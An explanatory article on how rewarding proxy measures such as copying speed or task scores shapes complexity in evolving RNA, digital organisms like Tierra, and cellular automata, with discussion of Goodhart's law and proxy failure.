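# Proxy Fitness Measures and the Failure to Select for Complexity in Evolutionary Systems

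## Fitness functions, proxies and measures of complexity

A proxy fitness measure is a quantity that an experimenter rewards in an evolving population because it is easier to score than the property the experimenter wants. The population may consist of RNA molecules in a test tube, computer programs, or simulated animals with bodies and nervous systems. In many such experiments, the desired property was complexity, meaning more parts, more intricate behaviour, and new abilities built on old ones. The experimenters instead rewarded something simpler, such as copying speed, the number of test problems solved, or the distance a creature travelled. Populations usually got better at whatever was rewarded, but whether they also became more complex varied between experiments.

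### Selection with and without a score

Evolution requires a population whose members differ (variation), pass some of their differences on to offspring (inheritance), and leave more or fewer offspring partly because of those differences (selection). None of this requires living things. If a computer holds a few hundred small programs in memory, copies some, deletes the rest, and alters an instruction here and there in the copies, the programs will evolve. Biologists distinguish the genotype, the inherited description of an individual, from the phenotype, the body or behaviour that results from it. An evolved program's genotype is its code, and its phenotype is what the code does when it runs.

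Most engineering uses of evolution rely on an explicit fitness function, a rule that scores individuals and so decides which reproduce. Suppose an engineer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. She generates 500 random programs, runs each on twenty test lists, and awards a point for every number that ends up in the right place. She then makes ten slightly mutated copies of each of the fifty best scorers, replaces the old population with these copies, and repeats the process. Selection depends only on the ranking. If the cut-off is 112 points, a program with 112 reproduces and one with 111 does not, whatever the reason for the extra point.

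The alternative has no scoring step. The experimenter builds a world with limited room and limited energy (or processor time), puts in individuals that can copy themselves, and lets them compete. An observer works out their fitness afterwards by counting offspring. Such a world can still reward particular traits without a fitness function. If short programs copy themselves faster than long ones, selection favours shortness as reliably as a rule that deducts a point per line would, and the designer may not have noticed.

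### Reward, measurement and aim

It is easy to confuse what an experiment rewards, what the experimenter measures afterwards and what she wanted to evolve. In the sorting example, the reward is points for correctly placed numbers. After a thousand generations, the experimenter might measure the average length of the programs and find that it has tripled. But she may have wanted programs with a rich internal organisation, in which some procedures build on others. That organisation is the intended trait. A proxy is any measurable quantity that someone rewards or reports in place of the intended trait, so points and length are both proxies here.

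The distinction matters because a bad proxy used as a reward changes which individuals breed, while one used only to report results leaves evolution unchanged but misleads readers. An experiment can have either fault without the other. Intricate machinery may evolve without anyone measuring it, or a reported measure may rise for a thousand generations while nothing of interest happens.

A better measure of complexity therefore does not, by itself, produce more complexity. If an experimenter applies it to the survivors of a run that rewarded speed, she gets a more accurate description of what selection for speed produced. She could also add the measure to the fitness function and select for it. But its accuracy in populations that were not selected for it is weak evidence that it will stay accurate under selection.

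### Structural and functional complexity

Researchers have proposed many definitions of complexity, and for evolved systems the most useful distinction is between structural and functional complexity. Structural complexity is the number of parts an individual has or the length of its description, such as the length of a genome, the number of lines in a program or the number of connections in a network. Functional complexity is the amount of structure or information that contributes to what the individual does.

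Two programs can sort lists equally well even if one has 12 lines and the other has 1,000, 988 of which compute numbers that no later line uses. The longer program has more than eighty times the structural complexity of the shorter one, but their functional complexity is the same. Deleting each line in turn, rerunning the tests, and counting the lines whose loss changes the output gives 12 for both programs.

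This procedure has weaknesses. If the long program contains an essential line twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so the count leaves out both. A line that deals only with empty lists will seem to do nothing if none of the test lists is empty. Functional complexity is therefore always relative to a task or an environment, and an estimate of it is only as good as the tests used. Physical complexity, a measure that researchers have applied to digital organisms, includes this dependence in its definition by estimating how much information a genome holds about its environment. Structural measures avoid these problems. They are exact, they take almost no computation, and anyone can apply them to any system, which largely explains why people so often report them when they cared about function.

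The 988 idle lines could still become useful if a later mutation connected one of them to the rest of the program. Until then they are only raw material, and an experimenter who counts them as achieved function will overstate what evolution has done so far.

### Driven and passive trends

Even a real increase in functional complexity over a run does not by itself show that selection favoured complexity. Palaeontologists argued for years over the same inference in the history of life, and the terms of their debate also apply to artificial systems.

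In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard's steps are random, but he ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him from going the other way. Gould argued that life began close to the minimum complexity a cell needs to function. Lineages that changed at random could therefore spread only toward greater complexity, so the average and maximum complexity rose while the most common organisms, bacteria, stayed near the minimum.

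Reviewing the book for the journal *Evolution* in 1997, Richard Dawkins objected to its measure of progress and proposed defining progress as an increase in the number of features that contribute to whatever adaptation a lineage exemplifies. By that standard, he argued, arms races between predators and prey produce progress over long periods, and an organ like the vertebrate eye must have evolved through such an accumulation of features. The disagreement was therefore partly about which kind of complexity to measure, since Gould's wall applies to complexity of any sort across all of life, while Dawkins was counting something close to functional complexity within particular lineages.

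The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea made the dispute testable. The review article *Evolutionary Trends* reproduces his 1994 definition: a trend is passive if the forces on different lineages push in different directions, and driven if they mostly push in the same direction. When a passive trend has a lower limit, the simplest members of the population stay near it while the maximum complexity rises. In a strongly driven trend the minimum rises too, but a weak drive may not raise it, so the minimum is an imperfect guide. Another test compares an ancestor of middling complexity with its descendants. About as many descendants are simpler as are more complex if the trend is passive, whereas most are more complex if it is driven. This test requires an ancestor above the lower limit, because an ancestor at the limit will have more complex descendants in either case.

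Whether a trend is passive or driven can also depend on the scale of analysis. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates that a trend may be driven within each lineage but passive across all lineages together, provided that some lineages go up and others go down. In that case, Gould and Dawkins could both be right.

In an evolutionary experiment, the driving force of interest is selection for or against complexity, but McShea's category of driven trends is wider. McShea (2005) argued in *The evolution of complexity without natural selection* that the parts of an organism should tend to become more different from one another simply because each accumulates its own variations. Such a trend would run through all lineages and so count as driven, but the cause would be a constraint on how organisms vary, not selection for complexity. McShea cautioned that this principle predicts only that the available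 variants become more complex on average, and that selection might strengthen that tendency, have no effect on it or cancel it.

Unlike palaeontologists, people who study artificial systems can rerun an evolutionary history with random breeding instead of selection, as researchers did in the simulated world Polyworld. If complexity rises just as far, selection did not drive the original increase.

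### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure once someone selects on it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them "for control purposes". *Building less-flawed metrics* traces the more familiar wording, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", to a later paraphrase by Keith Hoskins, and says that the social scientist Donald Campbell probably saw the problem before Goodhart did.

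As a slogan, Goodhart's law covers several different kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

- Regressional: selection on an imperfect proxy also selects the error in the proxy. Among simulated robots that each get one trial on random terrain, the top scorers include many that happened to draw easy ground.
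- Extremal: selection carries the population to values of the proxy at which the old relationship no longer holds. Among programs of ten to fifty lines the longer ones may well do more, but a population bred for length can end up with programs thousands of lines long and almost entirely idle.
- Causal: someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. An experimenter who notices that capable programs have large genomes, and who therefore pastes a hundred instructions into every genome, gets larger genomes and no new abilities.
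- Adversarial: another party, with different goals, takes advantage of the proxy. Harmless hoverflies with the stripes of a wasp escape birds that avoid stripes, and the more such hoverflies there are, the less stripes tell a bird about stings.

The adversarial label fits evolution, though a little awkwardly. Hoverflies leave more offspring when birds mistake them for wasps, but they don't intend to deceive the birds. An evolved program that earns points through a loophole in its test is a borderline case that could equally be classed as extremal.

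In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, someone sets a threshold and selects once, keeping every option whose proxy value lies above it. They mention evolution in a footnote as an important variation, in which the options kept in one generation determine which options are likely in the next. This makes a large difference, because selecting once can yield nothing better than the best individual already present, while evolution repeats the selection on mutated copies of the survivors. After enough generations, the population may be in a region where nobody has compared the proxy with the goal.

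The regressional mechanism is simple enough to work out exactly. Let each individual's score be the sum of its true trait and some noise. Trait and noise are independent and normally distributed, both centred on zero, with the same variance. An individual scores 4. How much of that is trait? Since trait and noise have identical distributions, neither has a better claim to the larger share, and on average they contribute equally. The two must add up to 4, so the expected trait is 2. When the variances differ, the general rule is

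expected trait = score × trait variance ÷ (trait variance + noise variance).

When the noise variance is three times the trait's variance, a score of 4 implies an expected trait value of only 1. Averaging repeated trials reduces the noise. If four independent trials with the same noise average 4, the noise variance of that average is a quarter as large, or three quarters of the trait's variance, and the expected trait value rises to about 2.3.

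*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, using Bayes' rule. This means discounting the score, as above. Discounting corrects the estimate, but it doesn't change which individuals breed if they all face the same noise, because halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged. It affects selection only when some scores are more reliable than others, for instance when a few individuals have had many trials and the rest have had one.

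In this example, the higher scorer is still the better choice, because a score of 6 implies an expected trait of 3. The experimenter overestimates her winners but is right to pick them. This depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and finds that long tails make the law more likely to hold. In an evolutionary experiment, a long tail might come from a bug in the scoring code that awards a million points to any program that crashes in a certain way. A moderately high score would still be good evidence of ability, but an extremely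 high one would probably be due to the bug.

### When stronger selection slows adaptation

The worked example covers one round of selection. Over many rounds, even well-behaved noise can make strict selection counterproductive, according to a mathematical model in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026).

Each individual in the model has a genotype, a single number representing its inherited fitness. Every generation contains *N* offspring. A child's genotype is its parent's plus a random mutation, and its phenotype is its own genotype plus a random error that it does not pass on. The *K* individuals with the highest phenotypes become the parents of the next generation, and each has the same number of children. Selection is stronger when *K* is smaller relative to *N*. The exponent γ, defined by *K* = *N*^γ, measures this strength,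 with lower values meaning stronger selection. In a population of 10,000, γ = 1/2 gives 100 parents and γ = 1/4 gives ten.

Cutting the number of parents at first increases the long-run speed at which the average genotype rises, but below a critical value of γ, further cuts reduce it. This turning point exists only if the noise is large enough. In the version of the model solved mathematically, mutations and noise both follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, and the noise must have a wider spread than the mutations. If its spread is narrower, keeping just a handful of parents is fastest, however large the population. For a population of a million, the solution gives an optimum of 100 parents when the noise is twice as wide as the mutations, 1,000 when it is three times as wide (a critical γ of 1/2) and 10,000 when it is five times as wide.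 These figures are rough because the solution describes the limit of infinite population size, which real populations approach very slowly. But simulations with finite populations show the same turning point, and so do simulations with normal distributions.

Very strict selection tends to lose the best genotypes. Only one or a few individuals in a generation have the very best genotype, and they are likely to have unremarkable luck. When selection is very strict, the phenotype needed to breed lies above even the best genotype in the population, so every survivor gets through partly because of exceptional luck, and the individuals with the best genotypes drop out. Under less strict selection, a top genotype with ordinary luck still gets through. Strict selection also leaves fewer lines of descent. By one approximation, two random individuals in the luck-dominated regime share an ancestor only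 a few generations back, whatever the population size.

This result matters in practice because the experimenter chooses the number of parents in an artificial evolutionary system, and results from a single generation will not reveal a bad choice, since the damage builds up over many generations. However, the model has important limits. It contains one inherited number and nothing that could count as complexity, and its noise is random error that evolution cannot exploit. No experiment has tested the model yet. Talyigás and colleagues suggest one in which microbes swim through a tube along a nutrient gradient and the experimenter varies how many of the best performers reproduce.

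### Does selection degrade its own proxy?

In that model, the relation between phenotype and genotype never changes; an unlucky choice of *K* only makes poor use of it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) defends the bolder claim that selection itself tends to make a proxy worse. The paper calls this effect proxy failure.

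Their title alludes to Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for each tail. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the money. In John and colleagues' terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for that goal. The terms are deliberately broad, so a regulator can be a government, or a plant that aborts some of its embryos and keeps those that give off a strong chemical signal. In an artificial evolutionary system, the experimenter with her fitness function is the regulator and the evolving individuals are the agents.

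According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards failure appears when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer many causal routes to the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. In the sorting example, suppose the goal is a program that can sort any list. A general sorting procedure and a stored table of answers to the twenty test lists both earn points, but only the procedure serves the goal. The experimenter's rule rewards both equally, so whichever is easier to reach by mutation will tend to arrive first. This can happen without deliberate cheating. John and colleagues argue that where agents are entirely passive, random mutation will sooner or later produce the properties that raise the proxy most efficiently, whatever their effect on the goal.

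The paper claims that proxies are under pressure to diverge from their goals, but not that they always do. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them. Others inflate, as school grades do, but may still rank people correctly. The paper also presents the step from complexity to failure as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. It argues that divergence stays within bounds wherever selection also acts on the regulator. For example, a plant that keeps the wrong embryos leaves fewer descendants. Most artificial systems lack this constraint. Nothing selects among fitness functions during an ordinary run, so the only correction comes when an experimenter is dissatisfied with the results and rewrites the function.

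In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, one of the commentaries published with the article, Pernu (2024) objected that the account is not fully general, and that whether a proxy fails depends on the wider view an observer takes of the system. For example, if a peahen's goal is healthy sons, a preference for enormous tails is a failure, because such tails are a burden. If her goal is grandchildren, the same preference may serve her well, since sons with enormous tails attract mates. The two descriptions differ only in the goal that the biologist ascribes to the birds.

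The objection is weaker when the experimenter stated a specific aim beforehand. If the aim was a program that sorts any list, a program that sorts only twenty lists has failed. The objection is stronger when the stated aim is complexity and nobody has defined what counts as complex. An experimenter who had structure in mind would then consider the 1,000-line program a success, while one who had function in mind would be disappointed, and no further fact about the program would settle which of them is right.

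## RNA molecules and computer programs rewarded for copying themselves

When an experiment rewards only reproduction, what evolves depends on how much an individual needs to copy itself. In a test tube at the University of Illinois in the 1960s, a viral genome needed very little to be copied, and it shrank to about a sixth of its original length.

### Spiegelman's RNA experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single strand of RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides. It includes genes for the virus's protein coat and for part of its replicase, the enzyme that copies Qβ RNA. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory had purified the replicase and found that it would copy the RNA in a test tube without bacteria, and that the copies could still give rise to complete viruses. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*,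 Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) asked what would happen to these molecules if all they had to do was multiply as fast as possible.

They mixed a little Qβ RNA with replicase and a supply of nucleotides, kept the mixture at 35°C for 20 minutes, and moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients but no RNA. The more copies a molecule had made by then, the more of them were likely to be in the sample. The group made 74 transfers. As copying sped up, slower molecules could also finish within 20 minutes, so the group cut the time to 15 minutes after the first 13 reactions, and later to 10, 7 and finally 5.

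After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more infectious RNA. By the ninth, RNA of the original length had disappeared. The molecules kept shrinking in steps, and by the 74th transfer they had lost 83% of the genome. At the end, the reaction produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as it had with the original virus. Since each molecule was 17% as long, the reaction made about 15 times as many new molecules per minute (2.6 ÷ 0.17). The shorter length alone accounts for a factor of about six, and Mills and colleagues inferred that the small RNA had also become better at interacting with the replicase.

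Inside a bacterium, a Qβ genome needs its coat gene to spread to new cells and its replicase gene to make the enzyme that copies it. In the experiment, Mills and colleagues supplied fresh replicase at every transfer and pipetted the RNA into new tubes, so it no longer needed either gene. It could not have used them anyway, because the tubes contained no ribosomes, which cells use to make proteins. But the replicase still had to copy those genes nucleotide by nucleotide, so a molecule that accidentally lost part of them took less time to copy and left more copies.

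According to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all its genes but kept the sequence by which the replicase recognises it. Random fragments of Qβ RNA cannot complete a round of copying, so the final RNA was more than a random fragment. Its structural complexity had clearly fallen, but whether its functional complexity had also fallen depends on the environment considered. The RNA could no longer function as a virus, but most of the sequence it had lost had been unused in the tube of replicase since the first reaction.

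Mills and colleagues wanted fast-copying molecules and selected for them, so this was not a case of a proxy failing either. They remarked that the outcome was what one would have expected. It is discouraging only for someone who hopes that selection for copying alone will build complex molecules. Even this system could acquire something new under new conditions. The same review describes serial transfers with ethidium bromide, a chemical that partly inhibits RNA replication. After 25 rounds, the RNA had three point mutations (changes of a single nucleotide) and resisted the inhibitor better than the original did.

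### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves. He hoped diversity and complexity would increase in it as they had in the Cambrian explosion, when dozens of major animal groups appeared. He rejected explicit fitness functions because he thought organisms should be free to invent their own, and he called simulations with predefined genes and fitness functions "dead ended, not alive".

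Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the programs take short turns running. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, though it deletes programs that make many errors earlier. Mutations come from random bit flips in memory and during copying.

Ray wrote the first program by hand, in 80 instructions. It finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts their addresses to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. Then it copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and releases the copy as an independent program. It does nothing else. It executes 839 instructions to make its first copy.

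### How processor time set the value of length

Ray set the number of instructions a program could execute per turn in proportion to the program's length raised to a power. With a power of 0, every program gets the same number of instructions, and with a power of 1, a program twice as long gets twice as many.

If two programs both execute ten instructions for every instruction they copy, which is roughly the ancestor's rate, a 40-instruction program needs 400 steps per copy and an 80-instruction program needs 800. Over 1,000 turns, they produce the following numbers of copies.

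| Instructions executed per turn | 40-instruction program | 80-instruction program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 for both (power 0) | 50 | 25 |
| Equal to length: 40 and 80 (power 1) | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional to length squared: 40 and 160 (power 2) | 100 | 200 |

In general, a program of length *L* that executes *c* instructions for each one it copies reproduces at a rate proportional to *L*^*p* ÷ (*c* × *L*), or *L*^(*p*−1) ÷ *c*, where *p* is the power. Ray called the setting *p* = 1 size-neutral because length then cancels out, though more efficient programs, those with a lower *c*, still reproduce faster.

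This matters for the programs that actually evolved. In a longer paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reported a program of 22 instructions that needed only 146 steps per copy. With 20 steps per turn, it would make about 137 copies in 1,000 turns, against 24 for the ancestor. With allotments equal to length, the figures are 151 and 95. The short program still wins under the neutral rule because it executes only 6.6 instructions per instruction copied, while the ancestor executes 10.5. The ancestor would pull ahead only at powers above about 1.35. (The calculation leaves out deaths and any interaction between programs.)

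In Ray's runs, program length depended heavily on the setting. When it favoured small programs, they shrank to between 22 and 30 instructions, in as little as 300 million executed instructions, and each run got stuck at its own limit. When it favoured large ones, programs usually grew gradually and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, though in one run they passed 23,000. Under the neutral setting, lengths stayed in the eighties for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions.

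The formula predicts the first two results but not that sudden jump. Ray had let programs in the neutral runs search far through memory for code, so that long ones could prosper if length gave them an advantage. Their length alone does not show that it did. Most of his observations on diversity were counts of different program lengths, a structural measure. Russell Standish later measured the information in Tierran programs and saw no growth in complexity. Statistics of evolutionary activity from a similar system showed no sign of open-ended evolution.

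Two communities died out after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had left the mutation rate per instruction unchanged, so a program ten times as long picked up about ten times as many errors in each copy. He suspected that hardly any of the long programs could still copy themselves accurately.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray studied interactions between programs mainly in runs that favoured small size. A Tierran program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and execute its neighbours' code. If one particular bit in the ancestor flips, the marker at the start of its copying routine becomes the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 and leaves the copying routine out of its offspring.

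The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own. It searches for the copying routine it lacks, and when it finds one in a neighbour, it runs the neighbour's code and copies itself. It harms its host only by competing with it, and it competes well because it is short. When hosts become rare, most parasites have no copying routine within reach and die, and the hosts then recover.

The parasite resembles the shrunken Qβ RNA, since both lost machinery that something in their surroundings provided. In Tierra, however, another evolving program provided it. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evaded their resistance. Ray called some later programs hyper-parasites. One was as long as the ancestor but differed from it in 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine overwrote the parasite's record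 of its own location and length. The parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite, which drove the parasites to extinction.

The hyper-parasite was as long as the ancestor but had an ability that the ancestor lacked, so its functional complexity had plausibly risen while its structural complexity stayed the same. Ray concluded that the programs were inventing their own fitness functions by adapting to one another. That describes the hyper-parasites well, but how processor time was allotted still mattered. The next programs to spread had 61 instructions and could copy themselves only beside others like them. Ray thought that this cooperation evolved because it allowed them to be smaller. Cheats with 27 instructions then exploited the cooperation.

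Ray examined a more intricate program, 36 instructions long, that had evolved by the end of a run of 15 billion executed instructions. The ancestor's copying loop copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to the start. The evolved loop copied three instructions per pass, so it needed the check and the jump only a third as often. It executed six instructions for each one copied, compared with ten for the ancestor's loop. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call loop unrolling.

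Ray judged the new algorithm much more complex than the ancestor's, though the whole program was less than half as long. Selection for fast copying had favoured a more elaborate mechanism as well as a shorter genome. But this was a single program from a run that Ray did not otherwise examine in detail, and the elaborate part served only for copying. He proposed adding other abilities by inserting useful code into the programs and allocating them processor time according to how well that code worked. The later system Avida rewards logic functions in much the same way.

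Parasites also affected how many kinds of program survived. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths into memory with mutation turned off, and after 30 million executed instructions only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the test with one type of parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

### RNA that encodes its own replicase

Norikazu Ichihashi and colleagues in Japan have studied hosts and parasites made of RNA. Their host RNA carries the gene for the catalytic part of Qβ replicase. They supply a purified set of bacterial components that can make protein from the gene, whereas Spiegelman's group supplied the finished enzyme. An RNA is copied only if it, or another RNA near it, encodes a working replicase.

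In a well-stirred tube, every molecule could use the enzyme, including those that had lost the gene for it. Copying errors regularly produce such molecules by deleting much of the gene but leaving the end sequences that the replicase recognises. These molecules are parasites in Ray's sense. The group therefore divides the mixture into microscopic water droplets in oil. A droplet that holds only parasites produces no replicase, and hosts in a droplet free of parasites can multiply undisturbed. Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, found that host and parasite numbers rose and fell in the typical cycles only when the system was in droplets.

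*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) describes one such experiment, which the group ran for 240 rounds, or 1,200 hours. In each round, they kept the droplets at 37°C for five hours, diluted them fivefold with fresh droplets, and stirred hard so that droplets fused and split. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that after 43 rounds, one host lineage and one parasite lineage had replaced the original RNA. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, which covers the first half of the experiment, counts at least two host and three parasite lineages. The final population contained three host and two parasite lineages. The shares of the host lineages swung between almost 0% and almost 100% until about round 190, but all five lineages persisted together in about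 the last 50 rounds.

To find out which RNAs depended on which, Mizuuchi and colleagues tested the most common RNA from each lineage. They let one host RNA produce replicase in a mixture that lacked one of the four nucleotides, which prevented copying. Then they blocked further protein production, added the missing nucleotide and a second RNA, and measured how much of each RNA the replicase made. At round 120, two hosts each produced a replicase that copied the host's own RNA, and one of these replicases also copied a parasite. By round 228, the replicase of one host, HL2, copied all five RNAs. Only HL2's replicase could copy one of the parasites, while any host's replicase could copy the other.

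The group also started a new series of transfers with just these five RNAs. One of the hosts soon vanished, perhaps because it had relied on an RNA that the group had not isolated, but the other four lasted for at least 22 rounds. In simulations, removing any one of the four tended to drive at least one other to extinction. When the group left out HL2 in the laboratory, the parasite that depended on it died out, as predicted. The group could not test the other three predictions because the RNA it had left out each time soon reappeared, probably through contamination or new mutations.

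### Complexity of the population and of its members

Mizuuchi and colleagues conclude that Darwinian evolution drives "complexification" in molecular replicators, meaning that more kinds of RNA come to replicate together and depend on one another in a larger network. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* uses the word similarly. It compares simulated networks of two and three members and finds that a host with one parasite, or two hosts with one parasite, can survive under a wider range of conditions than the other combinations. Parasites may therefore make it easier for a network to gain members.

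The RNAs in such a network are diverse and also affect one another. Five RNAs without these interactions would be just as diverse, but losing one would not change the other four. Removing members to see what else fails is the same test as deleting lines from a program, and the population partly passes it.

The case is much weaker for single molecules. The hosts that the group sequenced had evolved real adaptations, differing in which RNAs their replicases copied and which parasites they resisted. But these hosts were about 2,000 nucleotides long and still encoded only the replicase, and the parasites had lost that enzyme.

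The rise in the number of lineages is also weak evidence of a driven trend, because the experiment began with one lineage, the lowest possible number. The group restarted two further runs from about round 75, and both diversified similarly through different mutations. The result is therefore repeatable, but a passive trend away from a lower limit would be too. The matching of particular parasites to particular replicases is better evidence of selection.

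Ueda, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi (2023), in *Emergence of linkage between cooperative RNA replicators encoding replication and metabolic enzymes*, come closer to showing an increase in functional complexity within a molecule. In their experiment with cooperating RNAs that encoded a replicase and a metabolic enzyme, an RNA carrying both genes evolved, even though longer RNA takes longer to copy. Theorists had predicted that compartments could make up for the slower copying, because a dividing compartment may lose one of the two genes by chance if they are on separate molecules.

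Suppose a droplet holds two copies of each of two genes, all on separate RNAs, and splits in half, with each molecule equally likely to go either way. A given half receives at least one copy of each gene with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or about 56%. If the droplet instead holds two RNAs that each carry both genes, the probability is 75%. Where copying depends on both genes, the longer RNA can therefore gain more from keeping them together than it loses by being copied more slowly. Longer RNAs had no such advantage in Spiegelman's tubes. Still, the linked RNA combined two functions that the experimenters had provided at the start, and evolution did not have to produce a new one.

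A second long experiment by Ichihashi's group shows how much the outcome depended on the dilution schedule. The 2025 preprint *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system* reported on 5,000 hours of evolution, or 1,600 generations, in a flow reactor that diluted the droplets more often. Diversity fell, ending lower than it had under the slower schedule, and in the later stages RNAs frequently went extinct. The preprint attributes the extinctions to highly competitive parasites, and the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter reaction time between dilutions. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026), a news report on the published study, emphasises mixing. The shorter reaction time was a by-product of frequent dilution, whereas Mills and colleagues had shortened it on purpose to favour the fastest molecules.

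## Cellular automata rewarded for classifying patterns

An experimenter can reward a task that seems to require elaborate machinery, rather than fast copying, which requires little. Norman Packard tried this in 1988 with cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step according to a fixed rule. He rewarded rules for deciding whether the row held more ones than zeros. He used a single number calculated from each rule to judge whether evolution had favoured rules capable of complex computation.

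### Rule tables and lambda

In the simplest kind of cellular automaton, each cell is either 0 or 1, and the two ends of the row join to form a circle. All cells update at the same moment. A cell's new value depends only on its own current value and those of a few neighbours on either side, and a rule table lists the new value for every possible neighbourhood. With one neighbour on each side, the table has eight entries. This is the table for a much-studied rule, number 110:

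| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, ordered such rules by a number called lambda, the share of table entries that lead to any state other than the one designated as quiescent. If 0 is the quiescent state, five of the eight entries in rule 110 lead to a non-quiescent state, so lambda is 0.625.

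Langton raised lambda from zero in small steps and watched how randomly built rules behaved. At low values all activity soon died out, and at slightly higher ones it settled into short repeating cycles. As lambda rose further, patterns took longer and longer to settle and formed intricate structures, some of which moved. Beyond that range, the rows looked random. Langton reasoned that computation requires a system to store information, send it over long distances, and let stored and transmitted information interact. He found the best conditions for all three near the transition between order and disorder, and proposed that computation is most likely to emerge there, which is known as the "edge of chaos" hypothesis. For rules with two states, exchanging 0 and 1 turns a lambda of 0.25 into one of 0.75, so there should be two critical values, one on either side of one half.

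Langton warned that lambda is a poor indicator of behaviour when cells have few states and small neighbourhoods, so he used at least four states and five-cell neighbourhoods. Packard's automata had seven-cell neighbourhoods but only two states.

### Packard's experiment

*Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) describes Packard's work. Each cell had three neighbours on either side, so the rule table had 2^7 = 128 entries and there were 2^128 possible rules. A row that started with more ones than zeros was supposed to end as all ones, and any other row as all zeros.

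A cell in a cellular automaton cannot find the row's majority value by counting, as an ordinary computer would, because it has access to only seven cells. The obvious rule, by which every cell adopts the majority value in its neighbourhood, produces solid blocks of ones and zeros that remain side by side indefinitely. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das measured this rule's accuracy as zero in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*.

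Packard began with random rules spread evenly over all values of lambda. He ran each rule on many random rows and scored it by the average share of cells that ended with the correct value. He then replaced the worst rules with recombined and mutated copies of the better ones. After 100 generations, the rules clustered around lambda values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to his estimates of about 0.25 and 0.80 for the transition regions. He took this as evidence that evolution selects rules near the transition to chaos when a task requires complex computation.

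Lambda had no part in the scoring and served as a proxy only in the interpretation. That interpretation was valid only if selection had caused the clustering and if lambda indicated computational ability in rules of this size.

The score had a loophole. Some early rules flipped the entire row between all zeros and all ones at every step, and often happened to show the right answer at the final step. Packard closed the loophole by scoring several final steps. Mitchell and colleagues found the same rules in their early tests and varied the number of steps at random to deal with them.

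### A failed reproduction and an argument from symmetry

Mitchell and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as possible, though they could not obtain some of Packard's settings. They made 30 runs of 100 generations, with 100 rules in each population and rows of 149 cells. In every generation they tested all the rules on 300 new rows, kept the best 50 and bred 50 more. The evolved rules clustered near lambda values of 0.43 and 0.57, and none lay in the supposed critical regions.

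They then repeated the 30 runs with random breeding in place of selection. By generation 10, these populations had largely drifted to a lambda of about one half. Random changes lead towards the middle because far more 128-entry tables contain about 64 ones than contain 30 or 100. Much of the movement in the runs with selection therefore didn't need it. Selection made the movement faster, and after about generation 35 it pushed each population slightly to one side of the centre.

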